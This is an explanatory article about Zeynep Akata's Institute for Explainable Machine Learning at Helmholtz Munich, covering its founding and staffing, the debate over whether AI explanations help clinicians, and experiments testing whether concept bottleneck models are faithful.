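# Zeynep Akata and the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich

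## How the institute was founded

The Institute for Explainable Machine Learning (EML) is a small computer science institute at Helmholtz Munich, a publicly funded German research centre for health and environment. Its founding director is Zeynep Akata, a computer scientist who works on AI models that can generate explanations of their outputs. Akata took up the post on 1 January 2024, together with a professorship at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to Helmholtz Munich's *Institute of Explainable Machine Learning*, the institute aims to advance "the understanding of AI models" and so make more reliable and transparent systems possible.

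Although Helmholtz Munich is known for work on diabetes, lung disease and allergies, such a group fits there because the centre now builds a good deal of AI itself. Helmholtz Munich's *Computational Health Center* describes a whole department that develops predictive algorithms for molecular, imaging and clinical data, in the hope of new diagnostics and treatments. Many such models are deep neural networks, which learn a very large number of numerical settings from examples, and nobody can tell why a model gave a particular output simply by reading those settings. Biologists who want to learn something from a model's success and doctors who have to answer for a diagnosis need more than the model's output.

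Explainable machine learning is the name for methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a mole and returns "malignant". A dermatologist who gets only that word can accept it or ignore it. An explanation method might colour the parts of the photograph that counted most towards the answer, or add a phrase such as "irregular border". If the colour falls on the edge of the mole, the dermatologist has something to check against their own reading. If it falls on a ruler that someone laid beside the mole for scale, the model has probably learned the wrong thing, even if its answer happens to be right. (All this assumes that the coloured parts really did determine the answer, which is a hard thing to establish.)

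Akata's own interest is in the last step, communicating a model's decisions to people. In a TUM yearbook of new faculty (2024), she describes the problem as how best to do this in a form, such as natural language, that any user can understand, including those with cognitive or perceptual weaknesses.

### Career before Munich

Akata studied computer engineering at Trakya University in Turkey and media informatics at RWTH Aachen, then completed a doctorate in Grenoble in 2014, working at INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. The CV on Explainable Machine Learning Munich's *Zeynep Akata* lists a senior researcher at each stage: Cordelia Schmid for the doctorate, Bernt Schiele at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken (2014 to 2017), Trevor Darrell at Berkeley (2016 to 2017) and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam, where Akata was an assistant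 professor from 2017 to 2019. In 2017 Akata also received a grant for explainable AI from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Akata next moved to Tübingen, in October 2019, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (*Zeynep Akata*). Her post there, titled "Explainable Machine Learning", was a W3 professorship, the top grade in Germany, in a publicly funded research cluster on machine learning for science. By 2024, she had already held a professorship in the Munich institute's subject for four years.

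On 29 June 2023 the Alfried Krupp Foundation, a charitable foundation in Essen, announced that Akata would receive its €1 million prize for that year, for which there were 36 candidates. According to the foundation's announcement, *Computer scientist Zeynep Akata Schulz receives the €1 million Alfried Krupp Prize* (2023), the prize goes to young scientists in the natural sciences or engineering who hold their first professorship at a German university. Winners can spend the money on their research over five years with "maximum freedom". Counted from the announcement, the five years end in mid-2028, so about nine tenths of the period falls after the move to Munich. There seems to be no public account of how much of the prize went into the new institute, and the announcement doesn't mention Munich.

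### The date of the move

Akata gives 1 January 2024 as her first day as director in an interview published by Helmholtz Munich as *Extending the limits of our curiosity with the help of technological tools*. Her statement is the best evidence for when she started in Munich. Accounts of her career often put the move in 2023, which is slightly too early. The Krupp Foundation still presented her as a Tübingen professor at the end of June that year.

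The other records are consistent with this account. The University of Tübingen's *Alumni* page lists the professorship from 2019 to 2023, followed by the two Munich posts. TUM's *NewIn 2024* lists Akata among 14 new professors in its School of Computation, Information and Technology. By 1 May 2024, the institute appeared on Helmholtz Munich's *Org Chart* (2024), with Akata's name under it.

Neither Helmholtz Munich nor TUM appears to have published a dated notice of the appointment at the time. The interview carries only the date of its last update, March 2024, and TUM's list of new professors gives only the year. The University of Tübingen's *Newsletter Uni Tübingen aktuell Nr. 3/2023* (2023) reports the Krupp Prize but no departure, and its *Newsletter Uni Tübingen aktuell Nr. 4/2023* (2023) does not mention Akata. Neither issue has a column for people who are leaving, so these omissions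 are weak evidence of when she left.

The earlier date may simply reflect when Akata accepted the job, since a professor who starts on New Year's Day has presumably agreed to it the year before. It may also come from her CV, which lists three doctoral students at TUM as starting in 2023 and could easily suggest that the group was already in Munich.

### The joint appointment

German universities and research centres often make joint appointments, in which one person is both professor and institute director. TUM's *ZukunftsWissen Prize 2025 awarded to Zeynep Akata* similarly presents Akata's two posts as a single step, stating that she joined TUM in 2024 to head the institute at Helmholtz Munich.

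TUM provides the professorship for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning, in its Department of Computer Science. The DFG's *Professorin Dr. Zeynep Akata*, a record kept by Germany's main research funding body, lists it as a *Lehrstuhl*, or chair, but TUM calls it a professorship and uses "chair" for some of its 2024 appointments. The professorship brings students and the right to award doctorates, which a Helmholtz centre does not have on its own. The institute is made up mostly of doctoral researchers, so it could hardly exist without that right.

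Helmholtz Munich provides the institute itself and its surroundings. Asked what was special about the centre, Akata named its medical knowledge and its access to data and talented people. Day-to-day work seems to happen mainly at Helmholtz. The DFG lists the TUM chair's postal address as the Helmholtz campus north of Munich, though Akata also has an office at TUM's site in Garching.

Akata's full title at TUM is Liesel Beckmann Distinguished Professor. According to *TUM Liesel Beckmann Distinguished Professors*, from the university's Institute for Advanced Study (TUM-IAS), TUM wanted women to make up a quarter of its professors by 2025 and planned, as a first step, to create eight additional professorships for leading women researchers. The professorships are named after the first woman to become a professor at TUM, then called the Technische Hochschule München. They are also meant to honour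 outstanding women scientists whose careers can serve as role models, according to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *Giulia Zanderighi receives Liesel Beckmann Professorship*. Zanderighi, like Akata, combines the title with a directorship outside the university.

Akata's combination of running an institute and holding a Liesel Beckmann professorship is also fairly common at Helmholtz Munich. Juliane Winkelmann, who runs the neurogenomics institute, became a Liesel Beckmann professor in 2015, and Julia Schnabel, who runs the institute for machine learning in biomedical imaging, became one in 2021, both before Akata's appointment.

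### The institute's place in Helmholtz Munich

Akata's institute belongs to two larger bodies at once, and they do rather different things.

The Institute for Explainable Machine Learning (EML) belongs to the Computational Health Center, the department of Helmholtz Munich that develops AI and other computational methods for biomedicine. Helmholtz Munich's *Org Chart* (2026), dated 1 July, lists seven institutes in the center, which is headed by the computational biologist Fabian Theis. Three are biology institutes (computational biology, translational genomics and neurogenomics), and four are AI institutes (biomedical imaging, AI for health, human-centred AI, and Akata's). Eric Schulz, who heads human-centred AI, also came from the Tübingen cluster, and his membership there, like Akata's, ended in 2023. The center had the same seven institutes in May 2024, during EML's first months.

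The other body is Helmholtz AI, which serves all 18 research centres of the Helmholtz Association, including Helmholtz Munich. The association's *Helmholtz AI* describes a network for applied AI with one central unit and five local ones, each at a Helmholtz centre. The central unit is in Munich. According to Helmholtz Munich, the network's consultants provide machine-learning expertise to scientists across the association, and the network has begun to offer companies advice and access to computing. Both organisation charts list Theis, Akata and Stefan Bauer under Helmholtz AI but don't specify their roles.

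The double membership suits a group that works on general methods. The Computational Health Center keeps it close to people with medical questions and data, and Helmholtz AI connects it with scientists in other fields. Akata has mentioned earth observation and the environment, alongside medicine, as areas where existing machine-learning methods could quickly be useful.

### The founding aims and the institute in 2026

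In the Helmholtz Munich interview, Akata said the most exciting part of the job was the chance to build an institute from scratch. She wanted to add independent groups alongside her own doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and to guide them in their next steps. She also wanted to help create a hub for machine-learning researchers who would apply their findings to health and the environment and make the technology explainable, and therefore easier for people to use. These two aims are concrete enough to compare with the present, but only roughly, because she set no numbers or deadlines.

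The institute was built from scratch, but not all of its people were new. Of the 14 current doctoral students listed on Akata's CV, whose newest doctoral student entry is from 2024, nine had a Tübingen affiliation, four were at TUM and one was in Stockholm. Several of the Tübingen students finished during 2025, and Akata congratulated them on Bluesky. One of them, Karsten Roth, left for Google DeepMind in Zurich.

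By December 2026 the institute had replaced most of its doctoral researchers without growing much. Its website, Explainable Machine Learning Munich, lists 12 doctoral researchers, only four of whom were among the 14 Akata was supervising around the time of the move. Some of those 14 were mainly based elsewhere. The website also lists three postdoctoral researchers, one research scientist, and some visitors and students. Earlier in 2026, Helmholtz Munich's own page on the institute listed 11 doctoral and two postdoctoral researchers.

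Whether EML has become a hub for health and environment is harder to judge. The Helmholtz Munich page on the institute lists its research directions as multi-modality (models that combine, say, images and text), explainability, and zero-shot learning (recognising a category from a description without having seen pictures of it). Going by their titles, none of the nine 2025 conference papers on the page is about a disease, a patient or the environment. They deal with topics such as training vision-language models, editing the facts stored in a language model, and gender bias in AI assistants. Theis co-authored one and Schulz another, so there is some collaboration inside the department. Nine papers are only a sample, and general methods can reach medicine later through other people's work. Still, on this evidence EML is so far more a machine-learning institute located at a health centre than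 a hub for health applications.

The institute's website lists no group leader besides Akata. The Computational Health Center's roster for autumn 2026 has 40 principal investigators (researchers who lead their own groups), and Akata is the only one under the heading "Explainable Machine Learning". The roster is limited evidence that the institute has no other independent groups, because many of the headings give a group's topic rather than its institute.

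Around the turn of 2026, Helmholtz Munich was recruiting two principal investigators, with applications due on 11 January, and Akata shared the call on Bluesky. The advertisement, *Principal Investigators (f/m/x) for (i) AI in Biomedicine and (ii) AI Foundations*, places the posts in the Computational Health Center as a whole rather than in EML, so the search does not appear to be the start of the expansion. The contact for scientific questions is Carsten Marr, a director of the neighbouring Institute of AI for Health. Explainable machine learning is one of several possible directions for the AI Foundations post, alongside reinforcement learning and the efficient training of large models. A successful candidate could work on explainability, but nothing in the advertisement would place that person under Akata.

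The posts were for five years, with a possible route to a permanent job and a start-up package on the scale of a European Research Council Starting Grant, like the one Akata won in 2019. It is not clear whether anyone took up either post. In August 2026 Helmholtz Munich again advertised for two principal investigators, under the same title and with the same contact, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, circulated the call. That could mean that at least one post went unfilled in the first round, or that the department had money for two more. Applications for the second round closed on 27 September, and a recruiting symposium was set for 27 October. There seems to have been no public announcement of the outcome of either round.

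## Why Akata wants AI to explain itself, and what critics answer

In its mission statement, Akata's group says it wants to make AI more sustainable and trustworthy by building "vigilant AI systems with improved transparency" (Explainable Machine Learning Munich), though it isn't obvious what would make a system vigilant. As a result, these systems should be more accountable and comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Under a common reading of the law, described in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions* (Authaler, 2021), people affected by an automated decision must be able to get meaningful information about the logic behind it.

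Akata's own goal goes further. MCML's *Research Group Zeynep Akata*, a page from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (a joint centre of the universities LMU Munich and TUM), describes it as an AI that explains itself, learns from minimal feedback and interacts reliably with people. In Akata's work, explaining and learning from little grew out of the same technique. Leopoldina's *2025 “ZukunftsWissen” Prize for computer scientist Zeynep Akata* (2025), from the German National Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a system trained only on pictures of cats and dogs that can still recognise a zebra if someone has described zebras to it by properties such as hooves and stripes. Akata developed a method of this kind in 2013, and around 2015 she realised that the same properties could be used to explain the system's decisions. A system that recognises a zebra by its stripes can also point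 to the stripes when asked why it chose that label.

In conversation with Authaler, Akata distinguished two kinds of explanation. Introspection means looking inside the system, for example with a coloured map of the image. Justification means giving reasons that a person can follow, as when a system labels a bird a cardinal, names its red body, red beak and black face, and draws boxes around them. Akata compared this with questioning a witness in court to check whether their story is consistent. But a witness can tell a consistent story that is wrong, and a system can likewise name a red beak that really is in the picture even though the beak did not affect its answer.

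Akata made two further claims in a short film that MCML released in May 2026, *To Trust AI, We Need to Understand What Goes on Behind the Scenes*. First, she likens a foundation model, a large model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, to "a mirror to society", and says that if the mirror is distorted, so is the image. Second, she argues that explanations should help people build models, not only audit finished ones. Researchers would find the components responsible for a flawed decision and adjust them. This second claim is easier to test than the more familiar one about doctors and trust, because the people using the explanation are developing the model and can check whether the adjustment worked.

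### The argument, step by step

Akata has made her public case for explainable AI mostly in interviews and films, without setting out formal premises, but the missing steps of her argument are not hard to infer.

If a diagnostic model was right on 95% of past cases and a hospital now uses it on 1,000 similar patients, about 50 of them will get a wrong answer. The doctor has to decide whether to trust the model for each patient, and the 95% figure doesn't help because it is the same for all 1,000. Knowing the reason for each answer might help the doctor tell the right ones from the wrong ones. For example, the doctor can accept an answer based on the mole and reject one based on the ruler. Scientists face a similar problem when a model predicts something well and they want to know whether it has found a real regularity or a quirk of the data.

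The argument also depends on the assumptions that the reason is what actually produced the answer and that the doctor can tell a good reason from a bad one, even when the bad one sounds convincing.

A model can also give doctors information that differs from patient to patient by attaching a confidence score to each answer, which is easier than explaining it. If answers at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time and answers at 60% are right 60% of the time, the doctor knows which cases to double-check without seeing any reasons. So a defender of explanation has to show that reasons add something to good confidence scores, not just to a single average accuracy figure.

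### Is testing enough?

Doctors prescribe some medicines without anyone knowing exactly how they work. They do it because patients who took the drug in trials did better than patients who didn't, and most people find that good enough. Medicine also has long experience of treatments that made sense on paper and then failed in trials, which is a reason to put more weight on results than on mechanisms. Samek, in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that many people take the same view of AI: what matters is a good evaluation, and understanding is optional. (Wojciech Samek, a professor at the Technical University of Berlin who develops explanation methods, does not share the view.)

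Recent results make this position stronger than it was a few years ago. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches (Microsoft AI, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the work, describes a test in which the system or a physician starts with a short case summary and must request all other findings from a second model. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a newer study in *Science*, in which the system and generalist physicians again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures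 were 80% and 47%.

A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had reported a similar result in *Science* in April 2026. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In both studies, the argument for trusting the system is based on how well it scored.

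Samek answers that a model can get a good score for a bad reason. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark that happened to appear on many horse photographs. Its performance looked fine, and the problem was found only because researchers had developed methods for seeing which parts of a picture affected the result.

A defender of testing can reply that this was a bad test, and that a few horse photographs without the watermark would have exposed the model. That's true, but researchers got the idea of removing the watermark from the explanation. The horse example is therefore good evidence that explanations help people decide what to test, but weaker evidence that a doctor needs an explanation for each patient.

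MAI-DxO was still wrong on about one hard case in six, and a doctor can't tell from its score which ones. But a doctor who gets 36% of such cases right without the system would have to be very good at spotting its errors for overruling it to do more good than harm.

### Shen's case against interpretability as a condition for trust

The medicines comparison is an analogy. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, tries to derive the conclusion from definitions. Trust, for Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, is always trust that a model will do something in particular. Shen calls this a contract, made up of the data the model will meet (D), the tasks it has to perform (T) and a rule (S) that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In slightly simplified notation, the trustworthiness of a model f is

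P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B ),

the probability that the model fulfils the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour, B.

Shen then ranks people's access to a model. At level 0 they don't know it exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent, at level 2 they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see how it works inside. Someone at level 2 can measure the model's performance on any task and any data, which is all the formula requires, so level 3, interpretability, is not necessary. Shen argues that it is also not enough on real problems, because understanding a complicated system on paper doesn't let people reliably predict what it will do, and even software engineers who can read every line of their code still test it.

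The proof depends heavily on being able to run the model on the right data. Shen acknowledges that people often can't, because the data don't exist yet or nobody has specified the contract properly, and must then infer the model's behaviour from other evidence. Interpretability can provide useful evidence and greatly reduce the amount of data they need. If researchers find that a model identifies chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can predict that it will fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon before they collect any.

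These situations are common in medicine. Rare diseases have few patients, hospitals differ, and nobody yet knows the correct answer for the patient being treated, so there is nothing to test the model against. Shen's result therefore weakens Akata's position less than it first seems to. It rules out the claim that nobody can trust a model without understanding it, but not the claim that understanding helps when there isn't enough test data.

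It is harder to answer Shen's other point, that people should aim for trust that matches how reliable the model is, not simply more trust. If the model is unreliable, an explanation that increases trust makes things worse. Leopoldina describes the purpose of Akata's research as making AI decisions more comprehensible and so increasing users' trust.

### Explanations that mislead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raised this concern about medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubted that existing methods could support decisions about individual patients. A heatmap on a chest X-ray, for instance, shows which part of the image influenced the model's answer but not what about that part mattered, and a doctor who expects pneumonia will probably supply a sensible reason that the model never used. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended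 rigorous internal and external validation instead, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

Other critics were blunter. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who said after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of scored criteria, which she argues are often just as accurate. Ghassemi and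 colleagues, by contrast, would keep the black box and test it more rigorously. Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when the data are a table of well-defined measurements, and more difficult with the photographs and free text that make up most of what Akata's group works with.

### What clinicians do with explanations

These arguments date from 2019 to 2022, and all of them make predictions about people. Researchers have since tested some of them.

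*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each received 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The other three each got GPT-4's advice in a different form: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

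| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (percentage points) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

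Step-by-step reasoning did best, beating the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. This is probably the best recent result for Akata's side. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the advantage remained. When they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect, though this also removed the cases where the advice had made the most difference.

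The table's last column matters most for the argument about telling good outputs from bad. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, and did better mainly because they followed right advice more often. Another awkward detail is that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap may well be larger with current models.

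*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, an August 2026 study of 46 physicians, is less encouraging. It reports that language model advice raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the advice came with a supporting citation, which is easier to check than most reasons. Among physicians who had been wrong on their own, 34% switched to correct advice without a citation and 77% with one. But among those who had been right, the share who kept their answer despite incorrect advice fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one. The citations seem to have made physicians trust the advice whether or not it was correct.

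*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. The studies are mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. Several of the better studies found little improvement. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI plus a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses.

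Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues note that in both of the successful studies, the designers had set out to counter over-reliance, for example by presenting the case for and against a diagnosis as in a courtroom. Ordinary explanations may not be enough to protect clinicians.

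Two other findings bear on Akata's aims. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. This weakens the case that explanations will help users spot bias, though it says less about whether they will help developers. Akata also wants explanations that any user can understand, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which lay people given explanations became more prone to accept the AI's errors, while experienced physicians resisted them better, so the users who most need an explanation may be the least able to check it.

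### Science and health in the group's own work

Akata's published work since the move to Munich has one clear example of the mission's medical side. *SemioLLM* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) gave eight language models 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and tested whether they could identify which of seven brain regions each seizure began in. Surgeons can sometimes cure drug-resistant epilepsy by removing that region. The study's reference answers are unusually reliable because the patients had stayed free of seizures for at least a year after such an operation. Akata was one of the five authors and helped supervise and fund the work, most of which took place in Tübingen.

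Without any special prompting, GPT-4 scored 52.3 and the open model Mixtral 51.7 on a 100-point measure of accuracy (the F1 score). Two clinicians scored 48.8 and 46.8, and a naive baseline scored 38.2. An epilepsy specialist then reviewed the written reasoning behind 81 answers from each model and rated 57% of GPT-4's outputs and 30% of Mixtral's fully correct. GPT-4's citations were accurate 77% of the time and Mixtral's 19%. Dani and colleagues also found correct answers based on invented knowledge.

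So two models with almost the same score gave reasons of very different quality, as one would expect from Akata's argument. But the study doesn't show that bad reasoning goes along with failures on new cases, which would have made the result stronger. And if the written reasoning isn't what produced the answers, Mixtral's bad reasons may be a poor guide to how far to trust its diagnoses.

The main environmental work is a systematic review, published in *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Magazine* in December 2024, of explainable AI in remote sensing (the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft). Akata is the sixth of eight authors. Such a review can be very useful to people in the field, but it surveys other people's applications rather than presenting a new one.

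There isn't much medical work beyond these two. MCML lists 62 papers by Akata's group, some of them two versions of the same work. Judging by their titles, three are medical: *SemioLLM*, the only one of the three with Akata as an author, and two versions of a 2023 project on segmenting medical images. Roughly a quarter of the list deals with explanations or the inner workings of models. Most of the rest is general research on vision and language, including generating images, compressing and merging models, and training them on pictures and text together. Similarly, none of the institute's 2025 conference papers had a medical title.

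Akata's most direct statement about AI in science is a contribution to a debate in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and it is a slightly surprising one. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice*, brought together four groups with different views. Akata signed the most enthusiastic, "More Like a Human Collaborator than a Software Tool", with Eric Schulz and four others. They argue that scientists should treat a language model like a knowledgeable research assistant, who does excellent work and sometimes makes mistakes. Scientists should check what it produces, acknowledge its help and take responsibility for the result, and they need no new rules for this. (GPT-4 wrote the first draft from the group's meeting notes.)

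The opposing group, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, raised the problem of opacity. They want small models for specific tasks, partly because researchers can interpret them. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, includes the groups' replies to each other. Akata's group answered that language models are popular because one tool does many jobs, and that only a modest share of applications would benefit from a purpose-built tool. They would let an AI system choose its own research topics, within ethical and legal limits, if it had a record of choosing well.

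Like the argument about medicines, this one rests on track record. The group did call for open models, partly for transparency and explainability, and a joint text by six people may not reflect every view of each. But Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman came closest to the institute's own rationale when they wrote that human understanding must remain a core goal of science even if AI systems can do without it. Akata's group disputed their view that people should keep control over the choice of topics, but didn't respond to the point about understanding.

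Akata and the critics disagree about whether an explanation gives the person deciding a single case anything that thorough testing doesn't. They also disagree about whether current methods produce faithful explanations, meaning ones that name what really determined the output. If the explanations aren't faithful, even a doctor who checks every reason carefully isn't checking what determined the output.

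## What the institute's experiments show about explanations

Researchers can often test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the property it names and checking whether the model's output changes too. Akata's group has run several such experiments since the move to Munich. Existing methods have done poorly in them, including some closely related to Akata's own early work.

### From attributes to written reasons

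The 2013 method that lets a system recognise a zebra from a description has the name Attribute Label Embedding. It scores how well an image x fits a class y with the formula

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y).

Here θ(x) is a list of numbers describing the image, φ(y) is a list of the class's attributes (stripes yes, hooves yes, wings no), and W is a table of weights that the system learns from classes it has pictures of. The system chooses the class with the highest score. Because W connects image features with attributes rather than class names, anyone can add a class by writing down its attributes.

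In 2016 Akata, Trevor Darrell's group at Berkeley and others built a system that wrote a sentence explaining why a bird in a picture was, say, a cardinal. They trained it to write sentences that described the picture and let a second model guess the species. This made the sentences specific, but the training didn't require them to name what had led to the classification.

### Concept bottleneck models

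Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use their explanations to make decisions. They first score an image on a set of named concepts and then choose a class from those scores alone.

In an invented example, a model scores a photograph of a bird at 0.9 for "red belly", 0.2 for "blue crown" and 0.7 for "pointed beak". The weights on these concepts are 2, 0 and 1 for species A, and 0, 2 and 1 for species B. Species A gets 1.8 + 0 + 0.7 = 2.5 and species B gets 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so the model chooses A. If a user sets the "red belly" score to 0, A drops to 0.7 and B stays at 1.1, so the model chooses B.

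The user has learned that the number labelled "red belly" decided the answer, which is more than a heatmap or a written reason can guarantee. But that number is a checkable reason only if it depends on whether the belly in the picture is red. A model could instead recognise species A by its general appearance and fill in 0.9 because birds of that species usually have red bellies.

### Birds with one feature changed

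Ordinary photographs can't easily separate these two possibilities, because nearly every blue jay has a blue crown. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore made pictures of birds with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators are surprisingly bad at this. When the researchers asked one called FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. So they had it produce two pictures together, one of the altered jay and one of an unspecified bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to draw. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove it step by step. Both pictures started from the same noise, and at each step the method averaged the two wherever they nearly agreed. It did less of this averaging as the pictures took shape, so that the jay picked up the yellow crown but otherwise kept its own appearance. The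 researchers then discarded the second picture.

The researchers combined 33 species with 45 attributes and generated 500 pictures for each of the 1,485 combinations. A vision-language model then selected the 50 pictures of each combination that showed the new attribute most clearly. After human checks, 768 combinations with 32 attributes remained, totaling 38,400 pictures.

Bader and colleagues tested ten concept models on the 17 attributes that the models had learned from real bird photographs. Eight were versions of the standard design with different training methods and labels. One of the other two had a separate network for each concept. The other was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The table gives the results for four of the ten models, with the human result for comparison.

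| | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, two steps trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Standard model, two steps trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The first two models had scored about 96% on the same attributes in real photographs. On the altered birds, they reported the original feature more often than the one that had replaced it. This is strong evidence that they mostly inferred the concepts from the species, when they should have done the reverse.

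The left column is weaker evidence by itself, because a model that rarely outputs "yes" will score badly on it. The model with separate networks is an extreme case. The concept embedding model did best, and the gap between its two figures suggests that it responded somewhat to the changed feature, but it still missed the feature more than half the time.

The models may have failed because the pictures were artificial. That explanation is less likely, though still possible, because Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate classifier had recognised in 20 out of 20 pictures from the same generator.

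*SUB* also tests six CLIP-type vision-language models, which match pictures with text and which many newer concept models rely on. When choosing from a list, these models picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. Training on far more data therefore helps, but not nearly enough to make a concept score trustworthy, and *SUB* does not propose a fix.

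### Why accuracy hides the problem

A developer might expect a model with meaningless concepts to classify badly, and so to give itself away. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose authors include Akata, show why this often doesn't happen. In many recent designs, the first step multiplies the image features f(x) by a table of weights W₁ to get concept scores, and the second multiplies those scores by another table, W₂, to get class scores. Two multiplications in a row amount to one:

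W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x) = W f(x).

The model can therefore work like a classifier without concepts, whatever names people give to its intermediate numbers. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with vocabulary from Roman law. Both versions still got more than 85% of pictures right on ImageNet100, a test with 100 kinds of object.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a simple non-linear operation, which sets negative numbers to zero, inside the first step, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. With this change, random words lower the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points. The new design is less accurate than an unrestricted classifier, but also training it to imitate one raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, against 91.3% for the unrestricted classifier. They also propose checking a list of concepts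 before any training, by measuring whether each picture matches a few concepts strongly or many of them about equally. The irrelevant lists scored worse on all three datasets they tried.

This is a real improvement, but a drop of 25 points from the low 80s would presumably still leave a model right on more than half the pictures, with 100 classes and only nonsense words as concepts. A good deal of information unrelated to what the concepts mean must be getting through the bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues want further work on whether their improved models leak information in this way.

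Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), a team in Jena with no authors from Akata's group, examined the problem more directly in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They studied models made by adding a concept layer to a finished network, and they too found that random concepts did nearly as well as meaningful ones. They then used artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts, and replaced each model's learned second step with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. If the concept scores measure the concepts they are labelled with, the correct rule should work perfectly.

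The correct rule worked when the model had learned its concepts from pictures like those in the task. It scored 21% when the model had learned them from visually different pictures. It scored 4% in VLG-CBM, a published method in which an object detector labels the concepts automatically, and guessing would have scored 3%. Yet each model's own learned second step was right at least 99% of the time. It had in effect learned to identify the right class from wrong concept scores.

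Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. A concept such as "striped" may look different in the pictures used to teach it, and labels may be systematically wrong, as when a labelling model marks "boat" wherever it detects water. Random errors matter much less. When the team randomly mislabelled a quarter of the data, the correct rule still scored 98%. The 4% result is probably an unusually hard case, because the object detector was trained on natural photographs and struggled with plain shapes on a white background.

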